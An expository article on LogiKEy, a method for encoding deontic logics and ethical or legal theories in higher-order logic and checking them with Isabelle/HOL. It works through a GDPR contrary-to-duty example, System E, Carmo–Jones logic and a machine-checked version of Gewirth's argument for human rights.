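# LogiKEy: designing and machine-checking ethical and legal theories for AI

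## How LogiKEy encodes and checks a normative theory

LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology", is a method for writing ethical and legal rules in formal logic and testing them with theorem provers, which are programs that search for mathematical proofs. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) sets out the method and comes with a library of reusable files. It appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. A normative theory is a set of statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It may come from law, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, or from ethics, such as a philosopher's argument for human rights. The aim is to find out whether such a theory contradicts itself, and what follows from it, before a machine relies on it.

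### A check between the plan and the action

The machine has a planner and a separate ethical reasoner. The planner, which may be a neural network, a symbolic program or both, proposes an action. The reasoner uses the relevant facts and a written normative theory to determine whether the action is acceptable, and returns a verdict with an explanation. The system executes the action only after this check, at least if the action is critical. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of a smart home, which has to comply with data protection rules because it processes personal data continuously. Since the check does not depend on how the planner reached its proposal, people can inspect the governing norms even when they cannot inspect the planner. However, the check requires an accurate description of the action and the situation, which logic cannot supply.

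In machine ethics, the study of how machines could act ethically, such a system counts as an explicit ethical agent. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, take the term from the philosopher James Moor, who used it in 2006 for agents that reason from an explicit representation of ethical concepts. A lift whose doors cannot open between floors behaves safely, but it does not qualify because it does not represent any ethical principle.

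Several groups had built explicit ethical agents, or components for them, before LogiKEy. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe an early project that used the Athena prover to compare ethical codes for agents in charge of patients. Under the harshest code, an agent ends one patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and under the most benevolent it does not. Selmer Bringsjord's group built a reasoner for obligations that depend on context, and Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu automated the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when an action with a harmful side effect is permissible. Guido Governatori's team built a reasoner for rules that admit exceptions. Benzmüller and colleagues object that reasoners like Bringsjord's and Governatori's each come with one logical setting, so a user who doubts the logic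 cannot easily swap it for another and compare. They also object that earlier work by Louise Dennis expresses ethical rules with an operator without fully specifying its syntax and meaning. Dennis and colleagues' 2021 system can switch between a utilitarian and a Kantian reasoner, and it can adjust its values to the context. In their simplest example, poor visibility has a utility of −10 in the evening and 0 at night. The system offers a choice of ethical theory, but only among reasoners that its developers have already programmed, whereas a LogiKEy user can redefine obligation.

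### Obligation and possible worlds

A deontic logic is used to reason about obligation, permission and prohibition. A door can be open even though it ought to be locked, so a deontic logic needs a way to represent situations other than the actual one. It usually does this with possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be. For every world w, certain worlds are acceptable under the norms that hold in w. Logicians write Rwv for "v is acceptable from w" and call R the accessibility relation.

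The formula Op, read "it ought to be that p", is true at a world w when p is true at every world acceptable from w. The formula Pp, read "p is permitted", is true at w when p is true at some world acceptable from w. Permission is therefore the dual of obligation, since p is permitted exactly when not-p is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p). Similarly, p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory (Fp = O¬p).

Standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest logic of this family, adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

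- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

SDL also has two rules of inference, which let one infer q from p and p → q, and Op from any theorem p. SDL is elegant, but it gives bad answers once somebody violates an obligation, and logicians have proposed many alternatives. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to stay open for some time, so they wanted a workbench that lets users change the logic and keep the same tools.

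### Embedding a deontic logic in higher-order logic

LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into a single host logic, classical higher-order logic (HOL), which already has good theorem provers. Writing a new prover for each logic would be slow and require rare expertise. HOL, which goes back to Alonzo Church, is a logic of functions in which every expression has a type, and it can quantify over properties as well as things. The types prevent paradoxes, for example by ruling out a property that applies to itself. Two basic types are enough here, i for possible worlds and o for the truth values true and false. An expression of type i → o is a function that takes a world and returns a truth value. In Church's λ-notation, λw.(…) is the function that takes a world w and returns the value of the bracketed expression for w.

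The translation begins with the observation that a deontic formula is true at some worlds and false at others. In HOL, then, the formula simply becomes a function of type i → o. Negation becomes the function that reverses the value at each world, ¬φ := λw.¬(φw). The modal operators become functions that take a formula and return a new one:

- "possibly φ", or on the deontic reading "φ is permitted": λφ.λw.∃v.(Rwv ∧ φv)
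- "necessarily φ", or "φ is obligatory": λφ.λw.∀v.(Rwv → φv)

The first definition expresses the meaning of permission given above as an HOL term. It takes a formula φ and a world w, and returns true when φ holds at some world v that is acceptable from w. A formula is valid when it is true at every world, ∀w.φw. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for most LogiKEy work, hides these definitions by default, so users can read and write ordinary deontic formulas.

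A small model shows the definitions at work. Take two worlds, w₁ and w₂, and let p mean that the front door is locked. The door is open in w₁ and locked in w₂, and only w₂ is acceptable from either world. Applying the definition of obligation to p at w₁ gives

(Op)w₁ = (Rw₁w₁ → pw₁) ∧ (Rw₁w₂ → pw₂) = (false → false) ∧ (true → true) = true.

The door ought to be locked at w₁ but is open there, so the same model refutes Op → p, the claim that whatever ought to be the case is the case.

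Now suppose that no world is acceptable from w₁. Every condition of the form "if v is acceptable, then …" is then trivially true, so both Op and O¬p hold at w₁, nothing is permitted there, and axiom D fails. To exclude this case, the user adds one line, ∀w.∃v.Rwv, which requires every world to have at least one world acceptable from it, a condition logicians call seriality. D now follows, because if Op and O¬p both held at some world w, p would have to be both true and false at a world acceptable from w. Axiom K follows from the definition of O alone. Other conditions on R produce other logics.

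The embedding builds its quantifiers from those already in HOL. In HOL the statement ∀x.Px abbreviates Π(λx.Px), where Π tests whether a property holds of everything. The embedding makes this test relative to a world by defining Π′ as λΦ.λw.Π(λx.Φxw). "It is permitted that everything has P" then unfolds to λw.∃v.(Rwv ∧ ∀x.Pxv). The same definition covers quantification over individuals, properties and properties of properties. The user still has to decide whether "everything" ranges over all possible individuals or only those that exist at the world in question. Legal and philosophical texts seldom make this choice explicit, and it can change which theorems are provable.

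Benzmüller and colleagues call this a shallow embedding because it defines the operators directly as HOL functions. A deep embedding would store each formula as data and compute its meaning in a separate step, which usually requires proofs by induction that automatic provers handle poorly. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) acknowledge in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that shallow embeddings give up tools that work on the syntax of the embedded logic. Both kinds of embedding need a proof of faithfulness, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

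### Three layers, and traffic between them

LogiKEy arranges the work in three layers on top of HOL. The first, L1, holds logics and their combinations. The engineer selects a logic, finds or devises a semantics for it and encodes that semantics in HOL. A model finder then confirms that the encoding is consistent, and provers try to derive the logic's original axioms from it. After proving that the encoding is faithful to the logic, the engineer explores the logic's consequences and tests the encoding on benchmark problems. The benchmarks matter because a proof on paper does not guarantee that the code is free of bugs.

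Normative theories belong to L2. Before formalizing a statute or an ethical argument, the engineer decides how much detail to keep, which basic notions and relations the text uses, what its quantifiers range over, and whether it involves necessity, time or knowledge as well as obligation. These decisions determine which logic to import from L1. Benzmüller and colleagues advise running the provers throughout the formalization to catch mistakes and slow proofs early. They also acknowledge that legal texts leave many concepts deliberately vague. Experts can use the tools to see what follows from each reading of a vague term, and then choose among the readings.

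L3 consists of applications. The engineer picks a scenario, chooses an architecture for the governor (the component that checks actions), loads a theory and its reasoner from L2, and tests offline whether the governor answers sample queries correctly and fast enough. The engineer then tests the governor in practice.

A problem at a higher layer can lead the engineer to change the logic below. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students first encode "Carla knows that P" so that its truth depends only on whether P is true. Isabelle then proves that if P and Q are both true and Carla knows P, she also knows Q. This absurd result comes from the logic, so changing the story about Carla can't fix it. The students return to L1, turn propositions into functions from worlds to truth values, and define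 knowledge as truth in all the worlds Carla considers possible. With the same premises, the machine now finds a case in which she knows P but not Q. Legal texts can also prompt such changes. *LogiKEy workbench* (Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues, 2020), which documents the project's files, reports that an analysis of data protection rules led the researchers to add quantifiers to a deontic logic they had already encoded.

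### What the provers can and cannot settle

Sledgehammer and Nitpick, two tools inside Isabelle/HOL, do most of the checking. Sledgehammer sends a conjecture to a collection of external automated provers. If one of them finds a proof, the user inserts it into the file and Isabelle checks it. Nitpick looks for finite models, which are small arrangements of worlds and individuals like the two-world example above. It can search for a model in which all the axioms hold, or one in which they hold but a conjecture fails. Leo-III, an automatic prover for HOL, can serve as an alternative host and accepts several modal and deontic logics directly as input.

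The choice of tool depends on the question. To check entailment, or whether an obligation follows from a regulation, the user searches for a proof with Sledgehammer. Checking compliance, or whether an intended action accords with the norms given the facts, also generally calls for a prover. The norms are consistent if Nitpick finds a model in which they all hold, and inconsistent if a contradiction can be proved from them. The user can then look for the conflict among the axioms used in that proof. When an expected obligation fails to follow, Nitpick's countermodel describes a situation in which every norm holds but the obligation does not.

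A failed search by Sledgehammer or Nitpick is inconclusive. Sledgehammer may run out of time on a true conjecture, and Nitpick may find no model because every model is infinite. The proofs and models they do find are much more reliable. The available model finders return only finite models, which are always standard. This matters because provers for HOL use a semantics, due to Leon Henkin, that also admits some non-standard models, and a non-standard countermodel might refute a formula that is true on the standard reading.

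HOL is also undecidable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary HOL formula and always halt with the right answer about its validity. Many researchers in knowledge representation therefore prefer small, efficient logics. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that questions decidable in the original logic can remain decidable after translation. For example, the validity of □(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ∀w.∀v.(¬Rwv ∨ (φv ∧ ψv)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic with a known decision procedure. Isabelle and Leo-III pass problems of this sort to specialized solvers. For harder questions, Benzmüller and colleagues cite their case studies, in which undecidability was often not an obstacle.

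That is a good answer for a researcher, who can wait, rephrase the conjecture or supply an intermediate step, but a weaker one for a governor, which needs a verdict in time to act. Restricting the norms to a decidable fragment would help, but the same authors doubt that legal texts can often be reduced to propositional logic. Expressive power also sometimes makes proofs easier to find. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto cite an inference devised by the logician George Boolos, whose shortest proof in the kind of first-order calculus that automated provers use has too many steps ever to be written down. Once a person supplies one higher-order definition, the provers find a proof in milliseconds.

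### Whether to settle on one logic

In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto use LogiKEy's flexibility to make a general argument for logical pluralism. They oppose what they call "logical imperialism", the practice of building a large library of formal theories on one foundation that nobody may question. Their example is the convention, common in proof assistants, that dividing by zero gives zero. This simplifies automated proofs, but it also makes it a theorem that a single object is the result of dividing anything by zero. They accept that large projects need such conventions, but worry that later users, including AI systems, will mistake them for neutral facts.

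The strongest rival they consider is the philosopher Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, a single system designed for both mathematics and metaphysics. If one foundation is rich enough for every purpose, there is no need to keep the logic open to change. They reply that a rich foundation carries distinctive commitments, and researchers who reject some of them have to work against the system. They also reply that a foundation is a claim about which logic is correct, whereas LogiKEy is a way of studying such claims. Kirchner's earlier work supports the second reply, because encoding Zalta's system in HOL revealed that a known paradox had returned unnoticed.

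Because LogiKEy encodes every logic in classical HOL, a critic can object that it also rests on a single foundation. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto answer that they chose HOL for its expressiveness and mature tools, and that the method would work with another host logic. In practice the host has varied little. Work outside Isabelle has used systems at least as strong as HOL, such as Lean, and applications have stayed close to Church's original type theory. LogiKEy offers a real choice of deontic logic, which is the choice that matters for normative theories, but the choice of host logic remains mostly hypothetical.

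### Governors and classrooms

The top layer, L3, has made the least progress. The 2020 article left deployment in cars, smart homes and social robots to future research, along with simulations of agents that carry an ethical theory. In the same year, Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues wrote that L3 developments "have just started" and described the steps as plans. Later papers use the label L3 for more modest work. In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), it refers to assessing application scenarios inside the proof assistant, with no autonomous system attached. No later account of a LogiKEy-based governor, deployed or simulated, is known.

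Governors also exist outside LogiKEy. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces them to Ronald Arkin's design for restricting the lethal actions of autonomous weapons to what the laws of war permit, and to Alan Winfield's robots, which simulate the outcomes of candidate actions before choosing one. The design most similar to LogiKEy's is GRACE, which Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) present in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. One module derives the permitted types of action from explicit reasons, the AI agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything outside the permitted set. In their running example, an AI therapist has a rule to protect private data, and a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The rule stops the system from revealing the patient's location. A human adviser objects, and the system adds a higher-priority rule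 requiring it to report a foreseeable risk of harm. GRACE uses John Horty's logic of default rules and has no stated connection to LogiKEy. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but the full implementation is still in development.

LogiKEy has a longer record in teaching. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto report on three runs of a course at the University of Bamberg, from 2022/23 to 2024/25, in which computer science and philosophy students worked through a series of logics in Isabelle. Students wrote their own formalizations and tested them with Sledgehammer and Nitpick. The course also included a small demonstration of language models drafting formalizations for the provers to check. The groups were small and self-selected, and the researchers present their observations as impressions, without a controlled comparison. Isabelle's syntax and its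 installation on students' laptops caused the most difficulty. More than once, the researchers corrected a definition or added a missing premise in response to a student's question about a research file.

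## Data protection law and what follows when a rule is broken

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires companies to process such data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. The duty to erase is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that arises when another obligation is violated. A machine that reasons about law has to handle such obligations well to determine what is required after a violation.

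Obligations that apply when another rule has been broken are hard to express in deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with roughly these four statements. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The statements seem compatible, and none seems to follow from the others, but their obvious translations into standard deontic logic (SDL) always either contradict one another or include one that follows from the others.

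Benzmüller and colleagues found a similar structure around the GDPR and used it as a test case in their 2020 article. It consists of three norms and one fact:

- Lawfulness rule: a company must process personal data lawfully (Article 5), for example with the person's consent.
- Erasure rule: if a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay (Article 17).
- Retention rule: a company must keep data that it has processed lawfully.
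- Violation: a company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Only the lawfulness and erasure rules come from the GDPR. The researchers added the retention rule, which might come from a contract with the customer or from another regulation, and they made up the violation. The resulting problem is therefore not evidence that the GDPR contradicts itself.

### The contradiction in standard deontic logic

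Let l mean that the company processed Peter's data lawfully, and e that it erases them, so that ¬e means it keeps them. The Isabelle file also states that the GDPR protects the data of Europeans and that Peter is European. Both statements hold at every world, so the derivation can leave them out:

1. O l (lawfulness rule)
2. O(l → ¬e) (retention rule)
3. ¬l → O e (erasure rule)
4. ¬l (violation)
5. O¬e (from 1 and 2, by axiom K)
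6. O e (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬(O e ∧ O¬e) (axiom D, which contradicts 5 and 6)

Nitpick found no model in which the norms and the violation both hold, and one of Isabelle's provers confirmed the contradiction within a few milliseconds. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the provers also derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought to keep them, and that there is an obligation to kill Mary, a person who has no part in the example.

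Dropping axiom D would remove the formal contradiction but leave the machine with the same absurd instructions. The recorded proof of the obligation to kill Mary does not use D. If O e and O¬e both hold, no world is acceptable, so everything is obligatory.

Moving the obligation operator does not help much either. If the erasure rule becomes O(¬l → e), the norms are consistent, but the rule follows from O l alone, because every acceptable world is lawful and a conditional about unlawful processing is trivially true there. The company would have an obligation to keep Peter's data and none to erase them. In the LogiKEy dataset, Benzmüller and colleagues test Chisholm's original case in SDL with the operator in both positions, and confirm by machine that SDL cannot handle it.

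### Ranking worlds in system E

SDL divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot distinguish a bad situation from a worse one. The philosopher Lennart Åqvist's System E ranks worlds instead. Its conditional operator O(ψ/φ), read "ψ is obligatory, given φ", is true when ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. A world where φ holds counts as best if it is at least as good as every world where φ holds. An unconditional obligation Oψ is an obligation given a tautology, so it is true when ψ holds in all the best worlds overall.

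In HOL, with Rwy for "w is at least as good as y", the operator is

λψ.λφ.λx.∀w.((φw ∧ ∀y.(φy → Rwy)) → ψw).

The part before the last arrow picks out the best φ-worlds, and the rest requires ψ at each of them. The norms become O(l), O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l). Three worlds are enough to satisfy them:

| World | Processed lawfully | Erased | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | no | best |
| w₂ | no | yes | middle |
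| w₃ | no | no | worst |

The best world overall, and so the best lawful one, is w₁, where the company keeps the data. The best unlawful world is w₂, where the company erases them. The norms all remain true even if the company is at w₃, where it has broken the lawfulness rule and not yet erased anything. If nobody kills Mary at w₁, there is no obligation to kill her.

Benzmüller and colleagues ran the example in system E. Nitpick found a model, so the norms are consistent in that system, and the provers timed out without deriving a contradiction. Nitpick also found a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary, so that obligation does not follow from the norms.

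System E does not restrict the ranking, so some conditions may have no best worlds. Every obligation under such a condition is then trivially true, including conflicting ones. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) also encodes stronger systems. System F adds an axiom that rules out conflicts under any condition that can occur, and it corresponds to rankings in which every such condition has a best world. The three-world ranking meets this requirement, so the data protection norms are consistent in system F too.

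The obligations that follow a violation also depend on how "best" is defined. Suppose erasing and anonymizing the data are the two leading remedies and neither is at least as good as the other. Then no unlawful world is best in the sense above, and everything becomes obligatory given the violation. Parent and Benzmüller offer an alternative definition, on which a world is best if no other is strictly better. The company then ought to erase or anonymize the data, which is surely more sensible.

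### Whether the encoded logic is the intended one

The provers worked on HOL formulas, so their results hold for system E only if the translation preserves meaning. The faithfulness theorem shows that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Without this equivalence, a prover might derive obligations that system E does not support, or Nitpick might refute obligations that it does support. The proof pairs rankings of worlds with models of HOL so that the same formulas are true in both.

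The theorem is about propositional formulas, but the data protection file also quantifies over data and people. This is harmless here because the file contains two data items and two people, so each "for all" abbreviates a finite conjunction. A formalization with an unlimited number of data items would need a stronger theorem.

Benzmüller and colleagues proved faithfulness with pen and paper, so no machine has checked that step. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) shows how to check it inside Isabelle. The method compares a deep embedding, which defines truth much as a textbook does, with two shallow ones. The maximal shallow embedding turns each formula into a function of the current world and the whole model (the worlds, the accessibility relation and the valuation). The minimal shallow embedding, the kind LogiKEy normally uses, keeps only the current world as an argument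 and fixes the rest as constants.

A recursive function maps each deep formula to its shallow counterparts. Isabelle then proves automatically, by induction, that they agree, showing that they agree on atomic formulas and that each operator preserves the agreement. Users would still want the shallow version for everyday work, since Sledgehammer proved 36 of 38 test theorems in the minimal embedding, 34 in the maximal one and 33 in the deep one. Benzmüller cautions that most of these examples are too simple to settle the comparison.

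The 2025 work covers propositional modal logic. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) adds quantifiers over individuals. Its variables are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they cannot name every individual in an uncountable domain. To solve this, Benzmüller and Kirchner use Isabelle to check a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every model contains a countable part where the same formulas are true. Their system has the same individuals at every world and no equality symbol. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller and colleagues list higher-order modal logic and the other LogiKEy logics as future work. SDL is close to what they have covered, because it only adds a condition on the accessibility relation. System E would need its own deep embedding.

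Even a mechanized proof compares two definitions that a person typed in, so someone still has to read the deep embedding and confirm that it matches the logic in the literature. This is much easier than the comparison it replaces.

### What the company ought to do now

The 2020 article does not report a query to system E about whether the company ought to erase Peter's data, but the answer is easy to work out by hand. The unconditional query O e fails in the three-world ranking, because the company keeps the data at w₁. The opposite query, O¬e, succeeds in every ranking that satisfies the norms. The lawfulness rule makes any world that is best overall lawful. Such a world is therefore also among the best lawful worlds, where the retention rule requires the company to keep the data. So a governor that queried system E about what the company ought to do would get the answer that it ought to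 keep data that the law requires it to erase.

Adding the violation as a fact changes nothing, because the HOL definition of obligation doesn't use the world x at which the obligation is evaluated. The user gets the answer "erase" only by putting the violation into the condition and asking for O(e/¬l), which is the erasure rule itself. System E therefore avoids the contradiction, but the user must still work out from the facts of a case which duty now applies.

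That step gets harder as the facts accumulate. Suppose the company has also copied Peter's data to a backup, b. The rule O(e/¬l) does not by itself give O(e/¬l ∧ b), since the best unlawful worlds with a backup may differ from the best unlawful worlds in general. An axiom called CV would often fill the gap:

(O(ψ/φ) ∧ ¬O(¬ξ/φ)) → O(ψ/φ ∧ ξ).

In words, an obligation still holds when a new fact is added, as long as that fact was not already forbidden under the old condition. CV is not part of system E, but Isabelle proved automatically that it holds if the ranking is transitive, meaning that if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c. If some best φ-world has ξ, then any best world with both φ and ξ is at least as good as that one, and by transitivity at least as good as every φ-world. It is therefore a best φ-world itself, so it has ψ.

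The converse fails, since Nitpick found a ranking in which CV holds and transitivity does not. A simple example is a cycle of three worlds, each strictly better than the next. The three together have no best world, so CV holds trivially for them, and it also holds for any one or two of them. Parent and Benzmüller ran similar experiments with other properties of the ranking. Their automated proofs show only that the property implies the axiom.

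### Obligations from facts in Carmo–Jones logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic that takes the facts into account. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) encodes this logic and proves the encoding faithful. The logic uses a function, ob, instead of a ranking. For each set of worlds, called a context, ob gives the propositions that are obligatory in it. Each world s also has a set of actual versions, av(s), which are the ways things can still turn out, and a larger set of potential versions, pv(s), which includes ways things could have turned out.

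The logic can then express two kinds of duty. A proposition is a primary obligation at s if it is obligatory in the context pv(s), and an actual obligation if it is obligatory in av(s). In both cases the context must also contain a world where the proposition is false, so that violation is possible. Suppose it is settled that Peter's data was processed unlawfully, which means that ¬l holds in every world in av(s). If the company can still erase or keep the data, O(e/¬l) yields an actual obligation to erase it. The company can have this duty alongside a primary obligation to have processed the data lawfully, which seems to match how a lawyer would describe the case.

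In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) ran a propositional version of the example in this logic, with a company boss in Mary's role. Nitpick found a model, and it gave countermodels to the obligations to keep the data and to kill the boss. The provers derived the obligation to erase, but the experiment used only unconditional obligation. The derivation went from ¬l → O e and ¬l by ordinary inference, without the machinery for actual obligations. The dataset contains a later version with quantifiers, which Benzmüller and colleagues describe as consistent and as giving intuitive answers.

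### What a faithful encoding inherits

A faithful encoding reproduces the faults of a logic along with its virtues, and the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen has found a serious one here. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proves that if A is obligatory, then almost any unrelated B is obligatory given that A is false. Applied to the data protection case, with k for "somebody kills Mary", the proof runs as follows:

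1. The lawfulness rule makes l obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. An obligation persists in any narrower context where it can still be met. So l is obligatory in the context "l or not k".
3. An obligation in a narrow context becomes a conditional obligation in a wider one. So "if l or not k, then l" is obligatory in the context of all worlds. This is equivalent to "l or k".
4. "l or k" remains obligatory in the context of unlawful worlds, provided that k is possible there.
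5. In that context l is false, so "l or k" amounts to k. Killing Mary is obligatory, given that the company processed the data unlawfully.

If the violation is settled and somebody can either kill Mary or not, killing her is an actual obligation. System E avoids this problem because a world where somebody kills Mary can rank below w₂.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the 2018 experiment, although neither Kjos-Hanssen nor Benzmüller and Parent draw this conclusion. In that experiment, l, l → ¬e and e are all unconditionally obligatory. By the first three steps, so are the weaker statements "l or k", "(l → ¬e) or k" and "e or k", where k now stands for killing the boss. The original statements cannot all be true, so the weaker ones are all true exactly when k is. Carmo and Jones allow obligations to combine whenever they are jointly possible, so k is obligatory unless it is impossible. Nitpick's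 countermodel must therefore be one in which nobody can kill the boss, and its countermodel to "keep" must be one in which the company cannot keep the data. Adding the harmless assumption that each of these acts is possible would bring both obligations back.

Kjos-Hanssen raised a first version of the objection in a 1996 term paper, *Models of the Chisholm set*, and Carmo and Jones responded by weakening the condition under which obligations combine. The later proof does not use that condition. The 2020 LogiKEy article mentions that Kjos-Hanssen had pointed out a limitation, but does not say what it is. Carmo and Jones changed their system again in *Carmo and Jones’ logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022).

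*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) reports that the revision reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose James ought to get an A if his grade is A or B, and a C if it is C or D. Then "A or C" is obligatory in each context. The revised conditions also make it obligatory in the combined context of A, B, C or D, and it stays obligatory when an A is no longer possible. The logic therefore implies that if James's grade will be B, C or D, he ought to get a C, even though a B is better. Kjos-Hanssen checked the proof in Lean, another proof assistant. LogiKEy's published encoding of the logic predates the 2022 revision and contains the conditions that the stronger objection depends on.

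## Checking arguments from Gewirth, Kant and Parfit

Moral philosophers, unlike legislators, have to argue for their rules, so a formalization in ethics can test the argument as well as the rule. A prover can establish that an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but this doesn't show that the premises are true. The difference matters in LogiKEy's largest ethical case study, an argument for human rights by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that nobody who acts can reject the conclusion without self-contradiction, so even a valid version of the argument fails by his standard if it needs a premise that an agent can consistently deny.

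### From acting for a purpose to having a right

Gewirth's conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which tells agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being covers the other general conditions of successful action, such as life and health. The argument runs in the first person:

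1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which makes me a "prospective purposive agent".
2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I consider it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a claim right to them, meaning a right that puts other people under a duty.
6. Every prospective purposive agent has the same right.

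The second step is not yet a moral judgement, since a burglar also considers burglary worth doing. Most of the dispute is about where the argument becomes moral between steps 4 and 6.

### Modelling "I" and "necessarily"

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller first published an Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). They explain the modelling in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). Their logic combines Carmo–Jones logic, which separates ideal from actual duties, with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. In Kaplan's logic, the truth of a sentence depends on a possible world and on a context of use, which consists of a speaker, a place, a time and a world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller simplify the context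 to a speaker and a world.

Kaplan's logic also supplies a suitable kind of necessity for Gewirth's claims. Kaplan calls a sentence valid if it is true in every context, at the world of that context. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Gewirth's steps are supposed to be similar, in that whoever reasons through them has to accept them simply by being an agent. They cannot be true at every possible world, because the agent might never have acted. Nitpick confirmed that this validity is weaker than truth at every world. Below, Nφ means that φ is true in every context.

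The formalization treats freedom and well-being as one property, FWB. One premise holds that if a purpose is good for an agent, and the agent needs some property to achieve it, then having that property is good for the agent too. This premise quantifies over all properties. A right is an obligation of non-interference:

RightTo(a, M) := Oᵢ(∀b. ¬InterferesWith(b, M a)).

An agent a has a right to a property M if it ought ideally to be the case that nobody interferes with a's having M.

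### How the machine proof reaches other people's duties

The proof gets from step 4 to step 5 as follows:

- My having FWB is a necessary good for me.
- Given that it is a necessary good, it ought to be the case that I have it.
- That condition holds at every world, so it ought ideally to be the case that I have FWB.
- It ought ideally to be possible for me to have FWB.
- It ought ideally to be the case that nobody interferes with my having it, which is what a right to it means.

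These steps rely on three axioms that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added. The first, "seeking the good", is ◇φ → O(φ/N Good(a, φ)), which means that any possible φ is obligatory given that φ is a necessary good for some agent a. The second, "ought implies ought to can", strengthens Kant's principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Kant's version is already a theorem of Carmo–Jones logic but is too weak for the proof, and Gewirth's wording supports the stronger one. Under the third, somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ can no longer come about. A fourth addition makes agency essential, so that anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them.

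Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the tools to find and fix these gaps, which they describe as minor issues in Gewirth's text. Nitpick found a model of all the axioms with one context, one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent. A standard laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

The third axiom looks doubtful. It implies that if an incurable illness rules out my well-being, somebody is interfering with it. The proof uses this implication as well as its plausible converse, that interference rules out well-being, because it replaces "possible" with "free from interference" inside an obligation.

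The axiom "Seeking the good" causes a more serious problem. In Carmo–Jones logic, a proposition can be obligatory under a condition only if both can be true together. The condition N Good(a, φ) is true at every world or at none, so the axiom makes this condition true whenever φ is possible. Everything possible is then a necessary good for everyone, including my lack of freedom and well-being. The theory therefore implies that I ought ideally to lack them and also to have them. Such conflicts are consistent in Carmo–Jones logic, so Nitpick still finds a model.

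Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not mention this consequence, but their proof relies on it. They derive the line stating that something is good for me from this axiom, without using the premise that I act for a purpose. The same proof therefore shows that individuals who never act also have rights.

A small change to the axiom repairs the proof. The new axiom applies only when φ is a necessary good, and reads (◇φ ∧ N Good(a, φ)) → O(φ/N Good(a, φ)). Because agency is essential, I act for some purpose in every context. Something is therefore good for me in every context, and so is the FWB I need for it. The proof then works only for agents, and the axioms remain consistent because the new one is weaker than the old one.

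### Whether a need gives other people a duty

The repaired axiom still contains the disputed step. A runner who wants to win needs the others to be slower, but does not have to think that they ought to slow down. Similarly, I could regard my freedom as indispensable and fight for it without believing that anyone has a duty to respect it. This gap is hard to see in the formal notation because Oᵢ does not record whose duty it is, so "I ought to pursue my freedom" and "others ought to leave me free" both become statements about what ought to be the case.

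Defenders reply that freedom differs from winning a race because an agent needs it for every purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth thought an agent who denied having the right would be accepting the loss of something she cannot do without. Her claim is prudential at first, but it becomes moral because it rests only on her being an agent, which is true of all agents.

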